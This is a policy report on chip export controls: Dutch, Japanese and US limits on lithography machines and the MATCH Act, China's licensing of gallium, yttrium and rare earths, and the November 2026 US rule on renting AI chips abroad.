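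The Dutch government has barred sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000 series upwards. Japan introduced licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment the same year. In October 2023 the United States restricted two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report citing Reuters, says that members of the Dutch parliament questioned the effect on national sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of the two models and adopted the American wording, which kept the restriction the United States wanted and gave the Netherlands back formal control of its own exports.

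In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) created new versions of the direct product rule for chip-making equipment to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. BIS exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries. The same rule set a limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre on high-bandwidth memory sold separately. South Korean memory had no exemption, and the limit applied fully to SK Hynix and Samsung.

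The Netherlands and Japan also let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories, even models they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American officials and legislators have long wanted to end this difference from US rules, and the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would do so by law. It would cover all immersion DUV machines, among other equipment, and place special restrictions on factories linked to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

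Allies would have 240 days to adopt matching controls under the House version of the bill, and 150 days plus a waiver of up to 90 under the Senate version. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself through the direct product rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the United States could then block one foreign company from selling another a machine made entirely abroad, because virtually every advanced tool relies on some American intellectual property.

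The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the last legislator whose consent was needed had agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Negotiators had replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first. The change would make little difference if BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

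The Dutch government objects above all to the coercion. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg in June that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands "must happen on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). It prefers case-by-case licences to blanket restrictions (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill. In July, when legislators first planned to attach it to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

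*The Economist*, reprinted in the Hindustan Times (2026), argues that the bill would hurt Western firms and do little to slow China. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, and China provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This income helps pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein, and a ban would give Chinese factories more reason to buy from them. The bill would also limit the supply of older chips, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics.

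The same article contains evidence that lithography controls work. Industry insiders estimate that when Chinese factories make advanced chips on DUV machines, the yield (the share of usable chips on a wafer) is about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, so they need twice as many wafers for the same output. But these low yields result mainly from the existing ban on EUV machines. A ban on new DUV sales would add less, because by one estimate Chinese factories already own 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have bought enough of them to expand for three years.

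Supporters of the bill reply that American companies already face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, says that allied companies fill the orders American toolmakers have to refuse, so the toolmakers lose sales and China still gets the equipment. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, who defends the bill for working with allies first and imposing extraterritorial controls only afterwards. His argument is a fair answer to the charge that Congress is bypassing diplomacy, but not to the Dutch complaint about sovereignty, because an ally that negotiated and declined would still face the American rule.

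Supporters have a stronger case on servicing, which affects the machines China already owns. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites experts who expect China to struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without foreign maintenance, and IO+ reports that yields would fall within 12 to 18 months. *The Economist* cites a lithography specialist who expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and learn from them. Neither prediction has been tested, since ASML has continued to service its machines in China. ASML's finance chief said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, so replacing the ban with a licence requirement could be worth a great deal to the company. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

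## Chinese controls on chip-making materials

China's controls cover refined metals and their compounds, which come at the start of the supply chain. Several of these materials have little to do with AI chips and matter far more for radar, batteries or ammunition, though news reports tend to group them together as chip materials.

### What each material does

Some of the metal wiring in an AI processor is tungsten, which chipmakers deposit from a gas into the narrow vertical holes that connect the transistors to the copper lines above. Each chip contains very little of it. Most tungsten goes into cutting tools, drill bits and other hard-wearing parts, and some goes into armour-piercing ammunition. China mines almost 83 percent of the world's supply, according to the US Geological Survey.

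Germanium is used mainly in infrared lenses and the cores of optical fibres, but advanced processors also contain minute amounts. Chipmakers mix it with silicon in parts of some transistors to let current flow faster. For the newest transistors, they grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium. China supplies about 60 percent of the world's germanium, according to *China’s germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*, an article on the trade site Mining.com.

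Yttrium, a rare earth, is probably the controlled material whose loss would most disrupt an AI chip factory, although almost none of it ends up in the chip. Factories etch wafers with plasma, an electrically charged gas that can also erode the machine's walls, causing them to shed particles onto the wafer. A coating of yttrium oxide protects the walls. PC Gamer's *Yttrium isn't just a word you can't pronounce* (2025) notes that such coatings raise yields. The coatings wear away, so factories must regularly replace or recoat the parts. Chip factories compete for yttrium with makers of jet engines and gas turbines, who use it to keep their blades from melting.

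Other rare earths have more indirect roles:

- **Polishing.** The rare earth in wafer polish is cerium, a light one that mines outside China also produce. It is on neither of China's 2025 lists of controlled rare earths.
- **Magnets.** Dysprosium and terbium help neodymium magnets stay strong when hot. A chip-making machine already in a factory can run for years on the ones in its motors.
- **Capacitors.** Makers of ceramic capacitors add small amounts of dysprosium, yttrium or holmium. Capacitors steady the voltage that reaches a processor, and the boards in an AI server hold thousands of them.
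- **Radio parts.** Scandium goes into components found in "essentially every 5G smartphone and base station", Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Reuters.

Silicon AI processors hardly need gallium, the material that gets the most attention. Manufacturers combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors that handle high frequencies and voltages better than silicon, for use in radar, phone amplifiers, lasers and power converters. An AI data centre may therefore contain gallium in its power supplies and in the lasers of its optical links. Schnebele (2026) lists high-performance computers among gallium's uses in the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium*, alongside defence and telecommunications equipment, and says that many defence uses have no effective substitute. A shortage would hurt the makers of military electronics first. Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs also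 treat gallium supply as a problem for national security and advanced weapons in *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*.

Antimony is used mainly in flame retardants and ammunition, although chipmakers also add traces of it to silicon to change its conductivity. Graphite is used mostly in batteries. The furnaces that grow silicon crystals have graphite heaters and supports, but manufacturers make these parts from high-purity synthetic graphite, so China's large share of natural graphite is a poor guide to their supply. China also controls "superhard" materials such as synthetic diamond, which wafer makers use for sawing and grinding.

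### Five layers of control

China has placed several measures on top of one another, and they do not all expire or pause together. On 5 December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Measure | Goods | Destinations | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| General licensing, announced from July 2023 onwards | Gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony, superhard materials, tungsten | All | In force |
| Notice No. 46 of 2024, clause I | All dual-use goods | US military users and uses | In force |
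| Notice No. 46 of 2024, clause II | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials; stricter checks on graphite | United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Announcement No. 18 of April 2025 | Seven rare earths | All | In force |
| Notices Nos. 55 to 58, 61 and 62 of October 2025 | More rare earths and related technology, superhard materials, battery materials, foreign-made goods | All | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

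The oldest of these controls are general licensing requirements. According to Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, China announced them for gallium and germanium in July 2023, graphite in October 2023 and antimony in August 2024. It added tungsten in February 2025. Exporters need a licence whatever the destination, so a Taiwanese or German buyer can run short even when China has no dispute with its government.

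MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) bans exports of the listed goods to the United States "in principle", which leaves officials room for exceptions. It also makes anyone, in any country, legally liable for passing Chinese-made goods on to American buyers in breach of the notice.

In November 2025 MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号* (2025) suspended only the second clause, for a year. The first clause, which prohibits sales of any dual-use goods to the American military, stayed in force. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese trade-control body that updated its notes after the suspension, confirms that exporters still needed licences for the other goods too. The military prohibition remained when MOFCOM renewed the suspension, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The sentence on passing goods through third countries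 was never suspended, but while the second clause is suspended it can only back up the military prohibition.

Headlines have blurred these differences. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), for example, was about gallium, germanium and antimony, which are not rare earths.

The rare earth controls of April 2025 have never been part of the truce. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025), which took effect on the day of issue, requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and other compounds, sputtering targets and some magnets. It also lists powders, the form in which coating companies buy yttrium oxide. If customs officers doubt an exporter's declaration, they can hold the goods until the doubt is resolved.

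In November 2025, MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended six measures, all dating from October 2025. No. 18 is not among them. The six include the 0.1 percent rule on foreign-made goods and the controls on industrial diamonds and lithium batteries that Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) mentions. On 9 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

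If the October measures came back, their effect on chip factories would be uneven. MOFCOM's list for the 0.1 percent rule included yttrium metal and yttrium targets but not yttrium oxide. A chamber part made in Japan with an oxide coating would apparently have fallen outside the rule, but the Japanese company would still have needed a licensed shipment of oxide to make it.

Kern (2026) argues in *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* that the latest extension conceded little, because the October measures were already frozen. This seems right for chip-making. The truce has paused the newest and broadest controls, but the control that affects chip factories most has applied continuously since April 2025.

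### Why gallium is hard to replace

China's share of supply varies considerably by material. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). For the rare earths used in magnets, the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share at about 60 percent of mining, over 90 percent of refining and almost 95 percent of finished magnets. China also accounts for 99 percent of primary gallium production.

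Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times what the world produces in a year. But the concentration is only about 50 parts per million, far too low for anyone to mine bauxite for its gallium. Aluminium refineries dissolve the ore in caustic soda, and some then use a resin to capture gallium from the liquid. The amount of bauxite they process depends on the demand for aluminium. When gallium becomes expensive, refineries that already have the recovery equipment can capture a little more, but the others would have to build it.

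The gallium market is too small to make recovering the metal attractive to refineries. American companies imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. To match the 19 tonnes the United States consumed that year, refineries would have to recover all the gallium in about 380,000 tonnes of bauxite, roughly a thousandth of what the world mines annually. One or two refineries could do this, but their owners would have to invest in a market where Chinese producers could push the price down whenever they chose. Those producers made 900 tonnes in 2025 and had capacity for 1,600. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up primary production between 2013 and 2016.

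Some of the old capacity may still exist. Schnebele puts it at about 120 tonnes a year outside China, against actual output of 9 tonnes. That would be six times American consumption, but nobody has shown how quickly plants that have stood idle for a decade could restart, or at what cost. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* also finds that the G7 countries could recover significant amounts of gallium and germanium relative to demand, but only with government support.

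Heavy rare earths are found in many countries, but they are hard to separate because they are chemically almost identical. Andy Leyland of the consultancy SC Insights made this point in August, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). Kern reports that the Australian company Lynas plans to start producing yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, and that USA Rare Earth had sent samples from a demonstration plant to one customer by November 2026. BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, finds in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) that refining outside China is growing, but from a small base.

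### Shipments and prices under the controls

The ban on sales to the United States had surprisingly little effect on American supplies of gallium. It was in force for nearly all of 2025, until China suspended it in November, yet Schnebele estimates that US imports of gallium metal more than doubled that year, from 11 to 25 tonnes. Consumption stayed at about 19 tonnes. The average import price rose about 30 percent, from $439 to $580 a kilogram, and imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter.

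Even before the ban, the United States bought little of its gallium directly from China. Between 2021 and 2024, China supplied 18 percent of its gallium metal imports, while Canada, Japan and Germany together supplied 66 percent. Since China produces nearly all primary gallium, these countries mostly sell metal refined from Chinese supplies or recovered from scrap. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) says that shortages led some American companies to redirect shipments through third countries. This fits with Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025*, which reports that China's total exports of gallium metal rose by about 21 percent in 2025. MOFCOM's threat to prosecute such transfers evidently did not stop them.

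General licensing is harder to avoid because it also covers third countries. The gap between Chinese and European prices is a rough measure of its effect, because if exports were unrestricted, traders could buy a metal in China and sell it in Europe until the prices were nearly equal. IEA (2026) compared the two prices in July 2026, and 72news.ru's *Цены на китайские редкоземельные металлы за рубежом взлетели в десятки раз* (2026) reports that Bloomberg did so in November. TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) gives the July figure for yttrium.

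| Material | Price abroad as a multiple of the Chinese price, July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | about 5 | 12 |
| Dysprosium | about 5 | 20 |
| Terbium | about 5 | 8 |
| Yttrium oxide | 150 | 125 |

The July and November figures come from different price surveys, so small changes mean little. But the gap for gallium more than doubled while China's ban on exports to the US was suspended, which suggests that licensing and the fear of further controls affect the price more than the ban does. Some of the rise for dysprosium and terbium is due to an American rule. From January 2027 the Pentagon cannot buy magnets that contain Chinese material, and traders told the price agency Fastmarkets that US buyers were paying more to secure other supplies before the deadline.

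Yttrium shipments have fallen the most sharply. China sent the United States 17 tonnes of yttrium products in the eight months after the April 2025 controls, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. Trade has since recovered a little. Oxide shipments to the United States have fallen 70 percent since the controls began, according to 72news.ru. Total Chinese exports of yttrium oxide are about two-fifths of their 2023-2024 average.

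Japan has fared worse, receiving 4 tonnes of yttrium oxide in September 2026, down from 51 tonnes a year earlier. By October its government was reportedly warning that the country was months from running out. Most of this stems from a separate dispute. TechNews links the tightening to remarks about Taiwan by the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026) describes tough new Chinese controls on dual-use exports to Japan early in the year. But Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron build many of the machines used in chip factories elsewhere, so the shortage may spread to Taiwan and South Korea through spare parts.

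China can also ease its export controls quickly. Its exports of rare earth magnets fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, 74 percent less than a year before, but rose to 5,952 tonnes in December, even though Announcement No. 18, the law restricting them, had not changed. Keen and Georges note that exports of some less processed rare earths, particularly the heavy ones, remained slow.

### What a complete cut-off might cost

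USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) modelled what the American economy would lose if China stopped all its net exports (exports minus imports) of gallium and germanium for a year. The scenario cuts off every country, so it is much harsher than the ban China imposed a few months later.

The model first works out how the market outside China would adjust. It subtracts the lost exports from supply, adds back whatever stocks and spare capacity are available, and finds the price at which the remaining supply matches demand. The price depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to it. For demand, the relationship is:

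quantity after ÷ quantity before = (price after ÷ price before)^elasticity

The estimated elasticity of demand for gallium is −0.53, so buyers cut their purchases only modestly when the price rises. In the main scenario, the price would rise to about 2.58 times its former level, leaving buyers outside China with about 39.5 percent less gallium (2.58^−0.53 ≈ 0.605). The price of germanium would rise by 26 percent and the quantity would fall by only 5.5 percent, mainly because stocks elsewhere could replace up to 58 percent of China's exports.

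In a second step, the model spreads the shortage over 405 American industries that buy from and sell to one another. It calculates the pattern of production closest to the old one that uses no more gallium than is available. For example, a laser maker would cut output, and then its customers would too. Unlike earlier models of this kind, it also accounts for the fact that only some of each industry's products contain gallium.

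| Metal cut off | Loss of US GDP, main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7 to 8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01 to 1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7 to 9.0 billion |

The loss from gallium would be about 0.013 percent of GDP, with nearly half of it falling on the semiconductor industry. Higher prices account for only 6 percent of the loss, and the rest comes from goods that companies could not make for lack of metal. A buyer who pays more can therefore get gallium only at another buyer's expense, which does not solve the shortage for the economy as a whole.

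Some of the model's assumptions overstate the loss and others understate it. The model does not let companies further down the chain switch to other components, which exaggerates the loss. It covers only one year, so it leaves out what happens once stocks have run out. It also measures GDP, which counts a missing radar component only at its price. The effect on the United States in 2025 was far milder than in the main scenario, because buyers could still get the metal from third countries. The price rose 30 percent, and imports increased.

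The IEA calculates that China's October 2025 controls, if applied in full, could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. Cars, other transport and electronics make up almost 85 percent of this, according to *Study* (2026) from NAM, an American manufacturers' association. The IEA's figure is the value of the goods whose production depends on the controlled materials, not a forecast of losses. It is far larger than the Geological Survey's estimate of how much output would be lost after companies had adjusted.

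### Could China stop AI chip production?

China's ban on sales to the United States could not have stopped AI chip production, even if companies had obeyed it perfectly, because it did not apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan or to the memory makers in South Korea. Gallium and antimony, which received most of the press coverage, are also among the materials that an AI processor needs least.

A cut-off of rare earths to every country would be much more dangerous. Within weeks of the April 2025 controls, some carmakers reduced production or temporarily closed plants because they lacked magnets, according to Enlit, an energy trade publication. These magnets are worth very little compared with a car. Chip plants would be similarly vulnerable to a shortage of the protective coatings in etching machines, which an advanced chip passes through many times.

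So far the evidence of harm to chipmakers consists of delays and costs. In *The world is running out of yttrium*, Jacobs quotes one semiconductor executive who rated the severity of the shortage "a nine out of ten", and another, Richard Thurston of Great Lakes Semiconductor, who expected longer lead times and higher prices even if factories did not shut immediately. In February 2026 Reuters found that shortages of yttrium and scandium had not yet reduced chip output, although two coating companies had paused production. American chipmakers were also waiting longer for scandium licences. China requires applicants to name the final user, and an American official told Reuters that China seemed to be singling out the semiconductor industry. However, scandium matters mainly for phone chips, so the licence delays are weak evidence of a threat to AI.

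Chipmakers can outbid other buyers of yttrium because they can afford almost any price. Even at the European price of $1.15 million a tonne, a kilogram of oxide costs $1,150, while an etching machine costs millions of dollars and each wafer it processes is worth thousands. Makers of turbine coatings would probably have to give up their supplies first. A high price for yttrium would therefore not stop an AI chip factory, though a physical shortage could.

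How soon that might happen depends on how much yttrium is held outside China, which is uncertain. Estimates range from one to twelve months of consumption, Jacobs reports, and one trader's inventory had dropped from 200 tonnes to 5. Chi Hin Ling of the price agency Argus told Bloomberg that traders sometimes turn up with 100 tonnes that nobody knew about. Factories could also go back to aluminium oxide, an older coating material that plasma wears away faster. They would have to stop their machines more often to replace parts and would lose more wafers to stray particles, so output would fall before it stopped.

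A cut-off would also hurt China. Chinese makers of phones, cars and computers buy many of their chips from the Taiwanese and South Korean factories it would disrupt, and Chinese AI companies still want Nvidia's chips. A long embargo would also make it profitable to build the separation plants that investors have avoided. The threat is more useful to China if it restricts supplies enough to worry its customers without closing their factories, and licensing lets it do this one shipment at a time.

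## Remote access to chips in other countries

Remote access means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them, without taking possession of them. A laboratory in Beijing can rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its code and training data over the network, train a model on the chips there, and download the finished model. By contrast, China can ration yttrium because a factory must have the powder to use it.

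A Chinese company that wants the use of a restricted American chip can also import it, buy it through a foreign subsidiary or acquire it from smugglers. Until November 2026 the need for an American licence depended on the route:

| Route | Who has the chip | Where it is | US licence before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | The Chinese company | China | Required |
| Purchase through a subsidiary | A Chinese-owned company | A third country | Required since November 2023 |
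| Smuggling | A concealed buyer | Usually China, after resale elsewhere | Required but not obtained |
| Remote access | An independent operator | A third country | Generally thought unnecessary |

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to a disclosure in the US House of Representatives reported by ChinaTalk (2026). Neither company needed to apply to rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator.

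### Why renting counted as lawful

American export regulations apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert. BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", who received only the results of a calculation. BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, which foreigners could use remotely as long as they could not download it and received no code or licence key.

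This reasoning suits a control meant to keep a sensitive object out of a rival's hands, because a rented machine cannot be copied or built into a weapon. It suits the chip controls much less well, because since 2022 they have aimed to limit how much computing Chinese developers can do, and a chip provides the same computing power whether it is rented or owned.

In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to chips shipped anywhere in the world "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement clearly covered chips shipped to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but it was unclear whether it covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. In the same rule BIS wrote that it was concerned China could use rented computing to undermine the controls, and it asked for public comments. According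 to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of advanced American chips as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power by November 2026.

### Attempts to restrict renting before November 2026

The Commerce Department began by proposing, in January 2024, that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned who was renting chips, but the rule would not have blocked any rentals. In January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

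The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published that same month, would have gone much further, requiring licences for advanced chips going to any country, with easier terms for close allies. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The rule would have limited renting indirectly, by requiring most operators planning the large clusters that Chinese laboratories rent to have a licence or approved status. A customer could have received chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS also introduced a control on the weights (the internal numbers that training produces) of the most powerful closed models. The control extended to models trained abroad on American chips, so a Chinese laboratory that trained such a model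 in Malaysia could have needed American permission to transfer its weights to China.

BIS announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It issued much narrower guidance at the same time, warning exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for weapons or military-intelligence purposes in China. The guidance also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. A 10-megawatt site can power roughly 7,000 H100s. The guidance was unlikely to affect a Chinese internet company renting chips for an ordinary chatbot.

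The announcement also left some companies unsure whether the 2023 headquarters test still applied to foreign subsidiaries. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that the confusion arose because BIS had moved the test into a section that the Diffusion Rule amended. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the test still applied, and added that "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

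BIS had by then begun to use licence conditions to regulate the renting of chips. When it eased its review of H200 exports in January 2026, it required applicants to list any remote users who were based in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies were, and to show that the recipient would screen out unauthorised users. These conditions applied only to companies that sought a licence.

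Congress considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's powers under the 2018 export control law to cover access through cloud services. BIS lobbied for the bill, and it had some support in both parties, but it has not become law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### The rule of November 2026

BIS finally restricted remote chip rentals with an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as evidence of a split within the government. The rule refers to "super intelligence" chips because an executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

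#### Knowledge and customer checks

Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it has "knowledge" that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese or other covered customers. The control also covers servers containing such chips, and related software and technology. It applies to a server built in Taiwan even if only a small share of its content is American. BIS allows no licence exceptions and will review applications case by case.

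BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds specific duties to the usual standard of knowledge, under which a seller already counts as knowing of a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable. A chip seller such as Nvidia should obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in a covered country directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

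A seller that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need a licence if it later provides covered customers with computing power above the threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The warning matters because the recipient may be a foreign company with no other contact with BIS.

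#### The threshold in chips

The threshold is "more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP". To find the aggregate, an operator adds up the TPP of all the covered chips to which the customers have access. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824 and one more takes the total to 12,000,656. The same division gives the limits for other chips:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
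|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small cluster by AI companies' standards. In early November, Oracle called off a deal with Tencent after American officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. The deal would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years. Even if these had been H100s, the lease would have been more than 130 times the threshold.

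But TPP measures speed, and a slower cluster can do the same work if it runs for longer. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. Running continuously, 757 H100s could do that in about five months. A laboratory can still train a model of moderate size on rented chips without a licence. It would have much more difficulty running the many experiments that precede a final run, or keeping up with competitors whose clusters are hundreds of times larger.

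*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, points out that chips outside entry 3A090 do not count. A Chinese company can rent any number of them abroad under this rule.

#### Linked data centres and covered customers

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one cluster among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centres". These are sites connected by a network, which can be purely digital, so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Common ownership alone does not link two sites, according to AnJie Broad, which also finds the text unclear on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. The second reading is much stricter but seems closer to the wording, which uses the plural "companies". Under that reading, ten Chinese start-ups renting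 100 H100s each at one site would together exceed the threshold.

The covered customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Macau and the D:5 countries together make up 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A Chinese founder or minority shareholder does not by itself make a company Chinese for this purpose. However, sellers have to ask about control as well as ownership, a requirement BIS intends as a defence against restructurings and spin-offs.

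BIS also covers computing power that someone else rents on a Chinese company's behalf. According to BIS's explanation, quoted by Holland & Knight, this includes cases where a customer outside the listed countries trains models for a listed company, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. Read literally, the last case could affect a European developer that rents a large cluster and sells Chinese businesses access to its model. Cluster operators would have to know what their customers do for their own customers, which few operators can check.

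#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre needs no licence to provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app, if the company relying on the exemption reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, and a system that generates new content does not qualify.

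The definition is narrow, but the exemption could still be large. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading could create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two biggest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance needs a great deal of computing to recommend videos and also develops language models, and the same chips can do both. An operator normally cannot see what a tenant is computing, so BIS would have to rely on the tenant's word or require some form of monitoring.

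#### The deadline for existing data centres

Data centres already supplying covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". AnJie Broad stresses that a pending application will not be enough. BIS sets no matching deadline for its decisions, and ChinaTalk notes that its processing times have risen sharply. Some operators could therefore miss the date through no fault of their own.

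Shipments already aboard a carrier on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Dechert also warns banks that a data centre may be unable to repay its loan if it loses its main tenant, and that the chips securing the loan may be worth less if the bank cannot freely sell them.

#### Licences for five countries

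BIS also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement depends on the destination and has no threshold, so sending a single AI server to a Malaysian bank requires a licence even if the bank has no Chinese customers. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in the five countries. When it reviews applications, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

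Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. The exemption gives companies such as Microsoft and Amazon a considerable advantage over local operators, which must wait for a licence. They are still subject to the restriction on serving Chinese customers, because section 744.24 has no exception for American operators abroad.

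The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS threatened import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion, and said it might put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List. These threats give governments in South-East Asia a reason to supervise their own data centres, which American officials cannot inspect without those governments' help.

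### The rule applied to particular customers

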